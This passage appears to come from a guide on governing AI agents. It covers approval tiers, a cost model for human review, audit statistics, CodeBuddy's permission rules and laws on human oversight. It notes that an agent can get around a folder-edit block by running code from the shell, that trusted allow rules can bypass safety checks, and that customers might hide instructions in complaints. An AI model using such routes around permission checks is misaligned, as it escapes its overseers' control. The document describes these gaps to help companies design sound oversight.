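- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing something that could make the company liable.
- Irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending a message or making a payment.
- Atypical behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
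- User-defined limits, such as a customer's instruction to ask before buying anything above a certain price.

A company can list most high-stakes and irreversible actions before launch. To catch atypical behaviour, it needs software that can compare the AI's actions with its typical behaviour and detect a departure in time to stop it.

IMDA lists payments as irreversible actions, so if the shop took the list literally, it would have to approve every $5 refund. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a similarly strict formula. The agent escalates if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit, so even a tiny irreversible payment goes to a person. Elsewhere, IMDA gives the option of requiring approval only above a preset amount. To set that amount, the shop needs to compare the cost of approval with the losses it prevents.

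### Tencent's default permissions

Coding agents make the sorting problem harder, because they can run thousands of different commands. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, sorts them by type, and IMDA reports these defaults:

- Reading files and listing directories needs no approval.
- Editing files needs approval, which lasts for that session only.
- Running a shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system, needs approval, which can become permanent for that command or project.
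- Fetching something from the web needs approval.
- Calling an outside tool depends on whether a rule allows it, forbids it or tells the agent to ask, with an extra check when a new tool server first connects.

Users can loosen these settings for a prototype or tighten them for a project that touches live systems. CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language. Before backing up a database, for example, it tells the user that the original data won't change.

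An action's type predicts risk well for reading but poorly for shell commands, which can do almost anything. CodeBuddy's product documentation, *Permission Rules*, describes several safeguards. A rule that forbids something always overrides a rule that allows it. The software checks each part of a chained command separately, so permission to run a status check doesn't cover a deletion added to the end. If a request needs approval and no one is there to answer, the software refuses it.

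According to the documentation, a rule against editing a protected folder blocks the editing tool, but the agent could still change the folder by running a small Python program from the shell. A sandbox prevents this by blocking the change whichever tool the agent uses.

Permanent approval also carries some risk. IMDA describes a safeguard that requires new approval for a suspicious command even if the developer has approved that kind of command before. According to the documentation, however, a rule from a trusted source allowing a command takes effect before the safety check and can bypass it. A developer who allows all shell commands to avoid the approval pop-ups may therefore also be turning off the safety check.

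*Magentic-UI* (2025), a research system for agents that browse, code and handle files, uses a language model to judge each action as it comes up. The model is instructed to require approval if the action is irreversible or potentially harmful, and to err on the side of asking. This covers actions that nobody thought to list, but the check is itself a prompt-level rule, and the model may misjudge an action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a more cautious approach, in which fixed rules forbid some actions and allow others, and a person reviews the rest. The company then has to choose how narrow to make the categories, because broad ones block safe actions and very narrow ones are hard to maintain.

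### When does approval pay for itself?

Let p be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes through, d the chance that the reviewer catches it, and c the cost of each review, including the delay. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss per action is p × L. If a person reviews the action, the company pays c and still loses L whenever the agent errs and the reviewer misses it, which comes to c + p × (1 − d) × L. Approval is cheaper when

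c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L,

which simplifies to

p × d × L > c.

The left side is the average loss a review prevents. As an invented example, suppose 0.5% of the payments an agent proposes are wrong, each wrong payment costs $2,000, the reviewer catches 90% of errors, and each review costs $3. The prevented loss is 0.005 × 0.9 × $2,000 = $9, so approval saves $6 per payment after the cost of the review. Over 1,000 payments, the company would expect to lose $10,000 without approval. With approval, it would expect to spend $3,000 on reviews and lose $1,000 to missed errors.

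The rule is a version of a standard model. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) traces the model to forecasting research done from 1977 onwards and states it for a perfect reviewer, where d = 1 and review is worthwhile if p exceeds c/L. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) also accounts for errors that remain after review and reaches the same condition in different symbols. As that paper points out, the condition implies that one confidence threshold won't suit every item a company processes, because the losses differ.

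The shop can rearrange the rule to calculate its refund limit. With the same p, d and c, approval is worth its cost only for mistakes that cost more than $3 ÷ (0.005 × 0.9), or about $667. Its $100 limit would be too cautious unless the agent got more than 3.3% of refunds wrong. The shop may have good reasons to assume an error rate that high at first, or to keep the lower limit as a precaution against fraud.

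L is smaller when an action can be reversed. Suppose someone catches 80% of wrong $2,000 payments in time to recover the money, at a cost of $50 each. The average loss falls to 0.8 × $50 + 0.2 × $2,000 = $440. Review then prevents only $1.98 of loss per payment, less than its $3 cost. In this case, the day-long payment queue would do more good than an approver.

The other numbers are harder to estimate than they look. In the $2,000 example, approval is worthwhile as long as the reviewer catches more than 30% of errors. Detection also depends on effort, so d and c rise together. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with AI reviewers checking AI-written drafts, where each look-up took three minutes and a missed error wasted ten hours. The reviewers caught 32% of planted defects with one look-up, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A full check takes 27 minutes and saves time on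 average if more than 4.5% of drafts are wrong. By the same arithmetic, a single look-up saves time above about 1.6%, so a quick check can be worthwhile when a thorough one isn't. Human reviewers' detection rates may not rise with effort in the same way.

A review costs more than the reviewer's wages because it delays everything behind it in the queue, and *Queue & AI* (2026) includes that delay in the cost. If a backlog raises the full cost of a review from $3 to $12, approval is no longer worth the cost in the $2,000 example, even though the agent hasn't changed. The company could hire another reviewer or raise the limit. It probably shouldn't let the queue grow and rely on reviewers to read faster.

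Reviewers also reject good actions. If they wrongly block a share f of the correct ones, at a cost of F each, the rule becomes p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × F. With f = 2% and F = $50, this adds about $1 to the cost of each review. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) notes that reviewers who replace a model's answer with their own improve accuracy only if they are right more often than the model on the same cases. If an agent is right 99.5% of the time, a reviewer who decides each case afresh and is right 98% of the time would lower accuracy.

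An agent can apply the same comparison itself when it decides whether to ask for help. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), a robot should ask a person if its diagnosis is right less than 59% of the time, and otherwise act alone. Doubling the penalty for asking lowers that threshold to 24%, so how often an agent should ask depends on how busy the people are as well as how good the agent is.

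### Where the cost rule fails

Comparing the cost of review with the average loss it prevents works worst for rare disasters. If a database command has a one in 100 million chance of destroying records worth $50 million, a review that catches 90% of such errors prevents an average loss of 45 cents, which is less than the $3 it costs. If the chance is really one in 10 million, the same review prevents an average loss of $4.50 and is worth the cost. No company could tell from its records which probability is right, but the decision depends on it. The average also leaves out the possibility that the company might not survive the loss.

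*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) lets an agent go ahead only if the expected loss is low and the chance of a loss above a set size is also below a limit. The second test blocks actions whose average loss is low but whose risk of disaster is too high, though someone still has to estimate that small probability. Dayos's ban on production deployments needs no such estimate. For actions that could ruin the company, removing the tool or capping the amount seems better than calculating the risk.

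Correlated errors cause a different problem. With p = 0.5%, the company might make about five wrong payments in every batch of 1,000. Or it might make none in 199 batches and then 1,000 in one, because someone uploaded an out-of-date price list. The rule gives the same answer for both because the average is the same, but the bad batch would cost $2 million. If the reviewer relies on the same price list, d falls to nearly zero for that batch. A daily cap limits the loss, and so does checking a few payments from each batch before releasing the rest, since finding one error can stop the whole batch.

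Errors can also spread from one action to the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls this a cascade and gives the example of a poisoned document that leads to an action. In IMDA's example, an invented stock figure leads an agent to order far too much inventory. Recording a stock figure is a minor, reversible action on its own, but L has to include whatever other agents will do with the figure before a person sees it.

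The rule also works only if p stays the same after the company announces a threshold. Customers who discover that the shop never reviews refunds under $100 may start claiming $99, which would raise the error rate just below the limit. The shop can review a few small refunds at random to discourage this. The rule doesn't work for harms that can't be converted into dollars, and it doesn't apply to decisions that the law requires a person to make.

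### Raising and lowering a tier

After launch, a company can estimate p by counting the agent's errors instead of guessing. A clean record is weaker evidence for dropping the approval requirement than people tend to assume.

If the error rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of finding no errors in n audited actions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, which is approximately 3/n. If a company audits 100 actions and finds no errors, it can say only that the error rate is probably below about 3%. If it finds one error, the bound rises to about 4.7%.

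Whether 3% is low enough depends on the size of the loss. With d = 0.9 and c = $3, approval of a $100 refund saves more than it costs only if the error rate exceeds 3.3%, so 100 clean audits are just enough to justify letting the agent handle these refunds alone. For the $2,000 payment, the threshold is 0.17%, or one error in 600, and the company would need about 1,800 clean audits before it could drop the approver. A company could therefore stop requiring approval for small refunds within a week but might never have enough audits to do so for large payments.

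Those audits have to be a random sample of the same kind of action. Auditing a hundred password resets doesn't measure the error rate on access requests, and a hundred tickets from one afternoon may all be easy for the same reason. If auditors catch only half of the errors, the upper bound on the error rate after 100 clean audits is about 6%, not 3%. The agent's own confidence score isn't a substitute for counting errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* warns that a score that is accurate for single pieces of text may not be accurate for the whole document.

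Dayos doesn't publish how many Tier 1 tickets its reviewer samples. If it were 20 every two weeks, a year of audits with no errors would give 520 audited tickets and an upper bound of about 0.6% on the error rate. Dayos already has better evidence for Tier 2, because an engineer examines every proposed fix. If the engineers actually check the fixes, how often they override each type of ticket would show which types are ready to move to Tier 1.

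Companies can also give an agent more autonomy by limiting the damage it could do. GovTech lets its programmers run coding agents in a sandbox, where the agents can execute some commands without constantly asking for approval. This makes sense even if the agents are no more accurate than before, because a mistake inside the sandbox does less damage. The drug maker MSD is building software that enforces its policies while agents run, and it won't enable its highest levels of autonomy until that software is in place.

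A firm should require less evidence to lower a tier than to raise one. Suppose the shop has let its agent make $100 refunds without approval and then finds two errors in the next 20 audits. This is weak evidence of a fault, since an agent exactly at the 3.3% break-even rate would make two or more errors in 20 refunds about 14% of the time. The shop should still restore approval while it investigates, because approval costs $3 a refund and leaving a faulty agent alone could cost much more.

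A change to the system can make its past record irrelevant even if nothing has gone wrong. IMDA suggests a light review for a small change to the agent's instructions, a full governance review for a new model or more autonomy, and an immediate new risk assessment for changes that affect high-stakes decisions. If the company replaces the model behind the 1,800 clean audits, it should probably restart the count, perhaps keeping the old tier for small refunds and restoring approval for large payments.

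An agent's good record in one job may not carry over to another. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) think fixed autonomy levels depend too much on judgement, so in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* they propose a continuous score that a company can monitor while the agent works. They tried the score in a simulated supply chain, where agents at each stage order beer from the stage before. More autonomy helped the agents near the brewery and hurt those near the customer. The overall link between autonomy and cost was weak, and this was only a simulation, but the result is a reason to collect separate evidence for each workflow before raising its autonomy tier.

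## Which decisions does the law reserve for people?

The shop could choose its own refund limit because the law rarely specifies who must approve a $100 refund. But in much of the world, several laws require a person to take part in decisions about someone's job, credit or housing, however accurate the system is. If the shop wanted AI agents to refuse applications for store credit and dismiss warehouse workers with low productivity scores, it couldn't decide whether to let them act alone just by comparing the cost of review with the losses it prevents.

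### Article 22 and the credit score that counted as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 covers a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects on a person or "similarly significantly affects" them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

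The article describes a right, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats it as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody complains. The prohibition doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

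The leading case on what counts as a decision is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

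The CJEU held that SCHUFA's production of the score was itself an automated decision, because lenders drew on it "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

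Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that human involvement at the banks made no difference, since the banks followed the score in almost every case. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, finds it less clear that a score is a decision, and points out that the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. The ruling sets no percentage at which reliance counts as strong, and it concerned two separate companies. Applying it to an AI agent and an employee in the same company is an extension, but a fairly natural one, because that arrangement protects the applicant no better.

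ExxonMobil's A2 autonomy level allows a system only to recommend. If the shop gave its credit agent that level and its staff accepted 995 of every 1,000 recommended refusals, a regulator could still argue that the agent was making the decisions.

It is less settled how Article 22 applies to an agent that takes many small steps. France's data protection authority published a note on agentic AI on 20 July 2026, but Inside Global Tech (2026) describes the note as exploratory, not a definitive statement of what the regulator expects.

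### The EU AI Act requires oversight, not approval of every output

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their intended use. Its list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants, deciding on promotions and dismissals, and assessing whether people are creditworthy. The shop's credit and dismissal agents would probably count as high-risk, but its refund agent probably wouldn't.

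Article 14 is mainly about design, so it falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and markets it or puts it to use under its own name. The provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough;
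- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. A company that built its own hiring agent would have the duties of both a provider and a deployer.

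Neither article generally requires a person to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. For other high-risk systems, the company must decide where to put its checkpoints, and under Article 14, the oversight must fit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy.

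These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. The delay doesn't affect Article 22 of the GDPR, so the shop can't use the extra time to automate its credit refusals.

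### California's law on dismissals

On 30 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The act, reproduced on the legislation-tracking site GovBuddy (*SB 947*, 2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for the decision.

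The employer must also give the employee a written notice when it announces the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on the system, that a human corroborated the output, and whom the employee can contact. The employee can then ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

The corroboration rule can miss errors in the data behind an output. The reviewer may corroborate the output with that same data or with other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. Suppose the warehouse scanners recorded one worker's parcels under a colleague's login. A manager who checks the worker's low score against the scanner data will find that they match. The act appears to accept that check, but a careful playbook would require a second source.

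National Law Review's *California's ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) notes that the act doesn't define "primarily relies" and predicts lawsuits over the phrase. Employers have an incentive to claim that a manager barely considered the system's score. The act partly counters this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The penalty is only $500 per violation, but a court can also award punitive damages and legal fees.

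SB 947 doesn't cover hiring. A broader version would have covered hiring, promotions and job assignments, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here!* (2026), but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2025. Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that Newsom called that version "overly broad" and pointed out that the state's forthcoming privacy rules already dealt with part of the problem.

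### California's privacy rules and the approver without power

Those privacy rules come from the California Privacy Protection Agency. According to its *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules apply to technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, meaning the business uses the output without human involvement.

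The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the test for human involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. Littler, an employment law firm, advises that these rules do not apply to an employer's tool if its reviewers meet this test. Without such a reviewer, the rules may cover even a simple program that screens out applicants who lack a certificate.

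A business whose reviewer fails the test must describe that reviewer's role in its notice to the people affected. The National Law Review gives the example of a reviewer without enough authority to overrule the system. So a company whose reviewer can only approve the system's decisions may have to tell applicants in writing that the reviewer can't change the result.

If a manager with full authority studies all the evidence before dismissing an employee, the privacy rules may not apply to the scoring tool. But if the employer relied primarily on the score, it still owes the employee the corroboration and notice that SB 947 requires.

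Some uses are unlawful even with human approval. SB 947 bans employers from using these systems to infer protected characteristics, or to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and then act against those workers. From 1 January 2027, another California law, AB 1883, bans AI surveillance tools that infer workers' emotions, with an exception for safety. A playbook should list such uses as forbidden, because an employee who finds them in the top approval tier might reasonably think a senior manager can authorise them.

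### Colorado replaced its AI Act

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then replaced it before there was much chance to see whether it worked. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026, and it covers decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a pending legal challenge by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the new law.

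Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It excludes routine customer-service triage and fraud prevention. It therefore does not cover the shop's refunds, but it probably covers its store credit.

The law applies when a system's output "materially influences" the decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. Unlike California's privacy rules, the law still applies when a competent person makes the decision. If a credit officer makes every final decision but starts from the agent's ranking, the shop still has duties to the applicant.

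The shop must tell applicants beforehand that it uses such a system. Within 30 days of refusing someone, it must explain in plain language what the decision was and what part the system played. The applicant can then ask to correct wrong data and have a "meaningful human review". The shop has to offer that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act doesn't define.

Colorado lets an agent refuse credit without human approval, but a person reviews the decision if the applicant appeals. A playbook needs a separate procedure for these appeals, with reviewers who are available after the decision.

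The details may change before January. The Colorado Attorney General's Office filed draft rules on 11 August 2026, and its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) sets a public hearing for 26 October. According to the legal blog Byte Back (2026), the draft contains detailed standards for material influence and meaningful review. Ogletree Deakins (2026), an employment law firm, says the draft stresses the reviewer's independence and authority to override. The act requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January, the day the duties begin, so companies may have very little time to adjust.

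### Banks have guidance without a threshold

The current US model-risk guidance for banks doesn't set a threshold for human approval. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the version from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, excludes generative and agentic AI. It also states that the guidance creates no enforceable standards and that supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

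That doesn't permit unrestricted automation, because supervisors can still criticise insufficient risk management when it contributes to unsafe practices or violations of law, as KPMG notes. Colorado's act also covers lending, but a lender can meet the state's notice duty with its federal credit notice if that notice contains everything the state requires.

The rules differ most in what triggers them and in when a person has to step in:

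| Rule | When it applies | What it requires of people | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision significantly affects someone | Human intervention on request, if the company relies on a contract or consent | Since May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | A system has a high-risk use | Competent oversight, with power to override and stop the system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
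| California privacy rules | Technology makes a significant decision without human involvement | Nothing for each decision, but adequate involvement takes the tool outside the rules | 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 947 | An employer relies primarily on a system to discipline or dismiss | Corroboration before the employer uses the output | 1 July 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | An output materially influences a decision in a listed field | Review on request after an adverse outcome | 1 January 2027 |
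| US model-risk guidance | A bank uses statistical models, but not generative or agentic AI | No enforceable requirement | Since 17 April 2026 |

### What makes a person's involvement count?

Colorado's definition of meaningful review is the most demanding of these. The company must designate a reviewer who can approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained, must consider the available relevant primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output". The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the system's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data it takes in and the main factors behind the output.

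California's test includes many of the same requirements. The guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018 do too. They require human review that is more than a "token gesture" and a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision.

If a supervisor can reject the agent's recommendations only with her manager's permission, the manager holds the authority, and the company should probably name him as the reviewer. The reviewer's competence also has to cover the specific system. An experienced warehouse manager may know the job thoroughly and still misread a score of 40 as "40% of the target" when it means the worker did better than 40% of colleagues.

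Draft-and-approve workflows are most likely to fail the law's requirement about what information the reviewer considers. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary, however carefully, hasn't considered the primary evidence. Colorado's law doesn't govern Bank of Singapore's workflow, in which managers review an AI-written memo about a client's wealth. But a lender that used the same design for loan refusals in Colorado would also have to give its reviewers the tax filings and bank statements, and expect them to examine those documents.

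None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review, but the other requirements imply one. Suppose a manager has eight hours to review 400 recommended dismissals, or 72 seconds for each. If it takes ten minutes to read a personnel file and compare it with the score, she can properly review 48. The company can't plausibly claim that she considered the evidence in all 400 cases, even if she has the right training and the power to reject every one.

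A logged click shows only that someone using the manager's account approved the decision at a certain moment. A low override rate doesn't establish whether reviewers are exercising judgment, and a company shouldn't respond to one by setting a rejection quota, which would only make them overturn some correct decisions. The company needs evidence of how reviewers reached their answers, such as which documents they opened and what reasons they gave.

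### The company answers for what its system tells customers

Outside these protected decisions, a company can let an agent act alone but remains responsible for the result. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a chatbot that only gave information.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight. The chatbot answered that a traveller could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. This was wrong, and the answer linked to a page stating that the airline didn't accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within the 90 days and got no refund.

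Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. Having the correct information on another page didn't excuse the airline, because a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

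A small-claims decision carries little weight as precedent, and a court elsewhere might use a different legal test. Still, the reasoning would work against the shop if its refund agent promised a customer money that the policy didn't allow. The playbook might require a supervisor to approve such a refund, but the customer has never seen the playbook. The shop would do better to restrict what the agent can promise as well as what it can pay.

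### What can a written framework prove?

The AI Act will require deployers to assign a reviewer, train her and give her the power to override. A dated playbook can show a regulator that the company did this. It can also show which rule applied on the day of the decision, if the company kept the old versions. Colorado requires deployers to keep compliance records for at least three years and suggests including the system's version identifiers and changelogs.

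A playbook can't prove that anyone followed its rule in a particular case. If a dismissed warehouse worker shows that his employer used a productivity system to make the decision, SB 947 shifts the burden of proof to the employer. A page stating that "a manager corroborates every dismissal" won't be enough. The employer needs the score, the evidence the manager examined, her conclusion and a copy of the notice.

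Air Canada relied on the terms of its tariff, the contract with its passengers, but the tribunal rejected this contractual defence because the airline never provided the relevant part. The tribunal also accepted Moffatt's figure for the bereavement fare, inferring that the airline would have produced evidence of a different fare if it had any.

Colorado's act states that complying with it is no defence under other laws, and that using an automated system doesn't excuse discrimination. It also generally voids contract clauses that protect a developer or deployer from liability for its own part in discriminatory decisions, with an exception for a developer whose customer used the system in a way the developer never intended.

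The 2024 Colorado law would have given playbooks more legal weight. It required deployers to have a risk-management policy, and it offered a defence to companies that followed a recognised framework, such as NIST's, and found and fixed a violation themselves. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the new law dropped many of the old procedural duties, including impact assessments. Until 2030, the attorney general must give companies 60 days to correct a violation before suing, if he thinks it can be corrected. He doesn't have to do this for companies that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

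A playbook can also become evidence against the company that wrote it. If it requires reviewers to read the whole personnel file, and the logs show that one manager approved 300 dismissals in an hour, a dismissed worker's lawyer can use the playbook to show what a proper review would have involved.

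## Who decides, and how do departments coordinate?

The shop's register entry for its refund agent is only a few lines long. Before anyone can write it, several departments have to review the proposal, and someone needs the power to reject it.

### From request to retirement

The head of support first has to request the agent, and "something to handle refunds" is too vague to review. Collibra, which sells data-governance software, requires each request to define the AI model, the data for training and running it, the output and the purpose. Its head of data privacy described the process in an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, before the EU had adopted its AI Act. When requests began arriving in large numbers, Collibra put them on hold while it worked out the criteria and who should apply them.

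A risk questionnaire then determines how much review the proposal gets and from whom. The head of support states which systems the agent can reach, whose data it reads and whether anyone can undo its actions. She wants approval and isn't an engineer, so some of her answers may be wrong. She might describe the agent's access to customer accounts as read-only without knowing that the refund tool can also change addresses. An engineer should confirm any answer that could send the proposal to a lighter review.

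Companies that build on an existing privacy programme commonly add AI questions to their privacy forms, according to IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025). This saves work, but a form designed to find personal data may cover very little about an agent that orders stock. Such an agent could spend $50,000 on the wrong shoes without processing any personal data.

Then the departments review the proposal. Collibra's lawyers check whether the use is legal wherever the system will operate, whether it could infringe intellectual property, and whether it uses more personal data than it needs. The security team checks the protections around the model and its data, and human resources joins if the system affects employees. For the refund agent, the shop's lawyers would ask what the agent can promise customers, since a tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's mistake. Security would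 test whether a customer could get an undeserved refund by hiding instructions in a complaint. Finance would work out how much the shop could lose in a day.

These reviews depend on each other. Collibra's lawyers generally can't judge a model's accuracy or the quality of its data, so they rely on the analytics team to assess both and on the business team to explain which decisions will depend on the output. If the support team later connects the refund agent to the gift-card system, the agent in use is no longer the one the lawyers approved.

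Someone also has to move the proposal through review, and Collibra gives this job to the department that wants the system. The department must answer each reviewer's questions and record their requirements. Giving it the job seems right, because it will have to meet those requirements after launch.

Collibra decides whether to go ahead before the analytics team gets the data or builds the model. Refusing at this point wastes very little work, but nobody can yet know how well the system will perform. The shop would need to decide again after testing, and the people deciding must still be free to say no.

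After approval, the agent goes into the register and starts work. Collibra monitors each system and periodically asks the reviewing group whether the use is still valid, until it replaces or retires the model. When a company retires an agent, IT has to revoke its access, support staff have to take over its open cases, and someone has to keep the logs for as long as the law requires.

Companies often record such duties in a RACI chart, which marks each role as responsible (does the work), accountable (answers for it), consulted or informed. The chart has no letter for the power to refuse. If it lists the legal department as "consulted", the lawyers may think they can block a launch while the head of support thinks she only has to hear them out. The shop could avoid that argument by adding a column:

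| Step | Who acts | Who can refuse | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Head of support | Her manager | Head of support |
| Risk questionnaire | Head of support and an engineer | Central AI team, by sending it back | Head of support |
| Reviews | Legal, privacy, security, finance | Each department, on its own subject | Each department, for its own advice |
| Decisions to build and to launch | An executive | The same executive | The same executive |
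| Register entry | Central AI team | IT, by withholding access until the entry is complete | Central AI team |
| Monitoring | Engineers and support supervisors | Any of them, by pausing the agent | Head of support |
| Retirement | IT and support staff | Nobody, once the permission has expired | Head of support |

### PwC Singapore's four roles

A real allocation of responsibility, which IMDA includes among its case studies, comes from PwC Singapore. The firm's in-house development team, called the AI Factory, built a system of three agents that drafts the research and analysis sections of internal reports. PwC divides responsibility for it among four groups:

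- The use-case owner confirms that the system meets a legitimate business need and suits its purpose. The owner remains accountable for responsible use and for making sure that people oversee the system properly.
- The technology risk management team helps assess security, compliance and other risks, and advises on controls over the models, tools, access rights and data sources.
- The AI Factory designs, builds and maintains the system. It also watches for changes in the underlying models and manages updates, so users don't have to.
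- The users, who are specialists in the subject, check each draft for accuracy and completeness, refine it and approve it before anyone relies on it.

Suppose a report goes out with the wrong revenue figure. The user who approved the draft without checking it is partly responsible. If the agents took the figure from an outdated database, the AI Factory also has a problem to fix. If users had only five minutes to check forty pages, the use-case owner failed to provide proper oversight. More than one group may be at fault, and dividing responsibility this way shows what to ask each of them.

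In IMDA's account of the case, the risk team "supports" and "advises", but IMDA doesn't say whether the team can stop a launch, or who can. A company copying the four roles should specify who has that power.

The split also works best for a system that only drafts. A user reviews every PwC draft before it has any effect, whereas the shop's agent pays refunds below $100 before an employee sees them. More of the responsibility for those refunds therefore falls on whoever set the limit and whoever watches the logs.

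IMDA's example divides the work differently. Leaders set the permitted uses and the escalation process, product teams build and test the agents, cybersecurity teams set minimum protections and try to break into the system, and users follow the policies and report problems. The example doesn't include legal or privacy teams. IMDA offers it only as an illustration, but a company that adopted it unchanged would have nobody to check that it meets the duties Colorado and California impose.

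### MSD's review routes

MSD, the drug maker, has 75,000 employees. If one in a hundred proposed an agent each year, the company would receive 750 proposals, or about 15 a week. It couldn't give all of them a full review, and most probably wouldn't need one.

MSD instead sorts agents into five levels of agency, based on factors such as what an agent can do, which permissions and data it has, and how closely people oversee it. According to IMDA, agents at the lower levels go through a quick, lightweight review, and those at the middle levels go through MSD's existing AI impact assessment. Agents at the higher levels go through that assessment too, but enterprise architects also examine how they fit with the company's other systems, and they are tested where appropriate.

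The quick route saves time only if MSD rates agents correctly, and the people proposing them have a reason to seek a low rating. An agent's rating can also become outdated. An agent that reads order records might qualify for a light review in March, then gain a payment tool in June. The playbook should treat the new tool as a new request, because otherwise a team could get any agent approved by starting small and adding to it.

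Companies also get agents through software they already use. In AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?*, Ashley Casovan, who runs IAPP's AI governance centre, gives the example of a routine system update that includes an agentic chatbot. Since nobody requested that agent, the company has no completed questionnaire for it.

By default, MSD requires vendors' agents to stay inside the vendors' own products. An agent built into a human-resources product, for example, could work with the records there but couldn't carry them into the finance system. MSD reasons that vendors test their agents within their own products but may not have tested how they behave across several companies' software.

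This rule limits the harm from an agent that MSD hasn't examined closely, even if MSD misses a software update. But it doesn't protect against mistakes inside the product. A payroll vendor's agent can underpay thousands of people without leaving the payroll system. A company still needs its own review of vendors' agents that do sensitive work, and IMDA suggests asking for logs of the agent's actions and for access keys limited to what it needs. If the vendor can't supply them, the company can look for another product or keep the agent away from sensitive data.

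### Why every agent needs an owner and an identity

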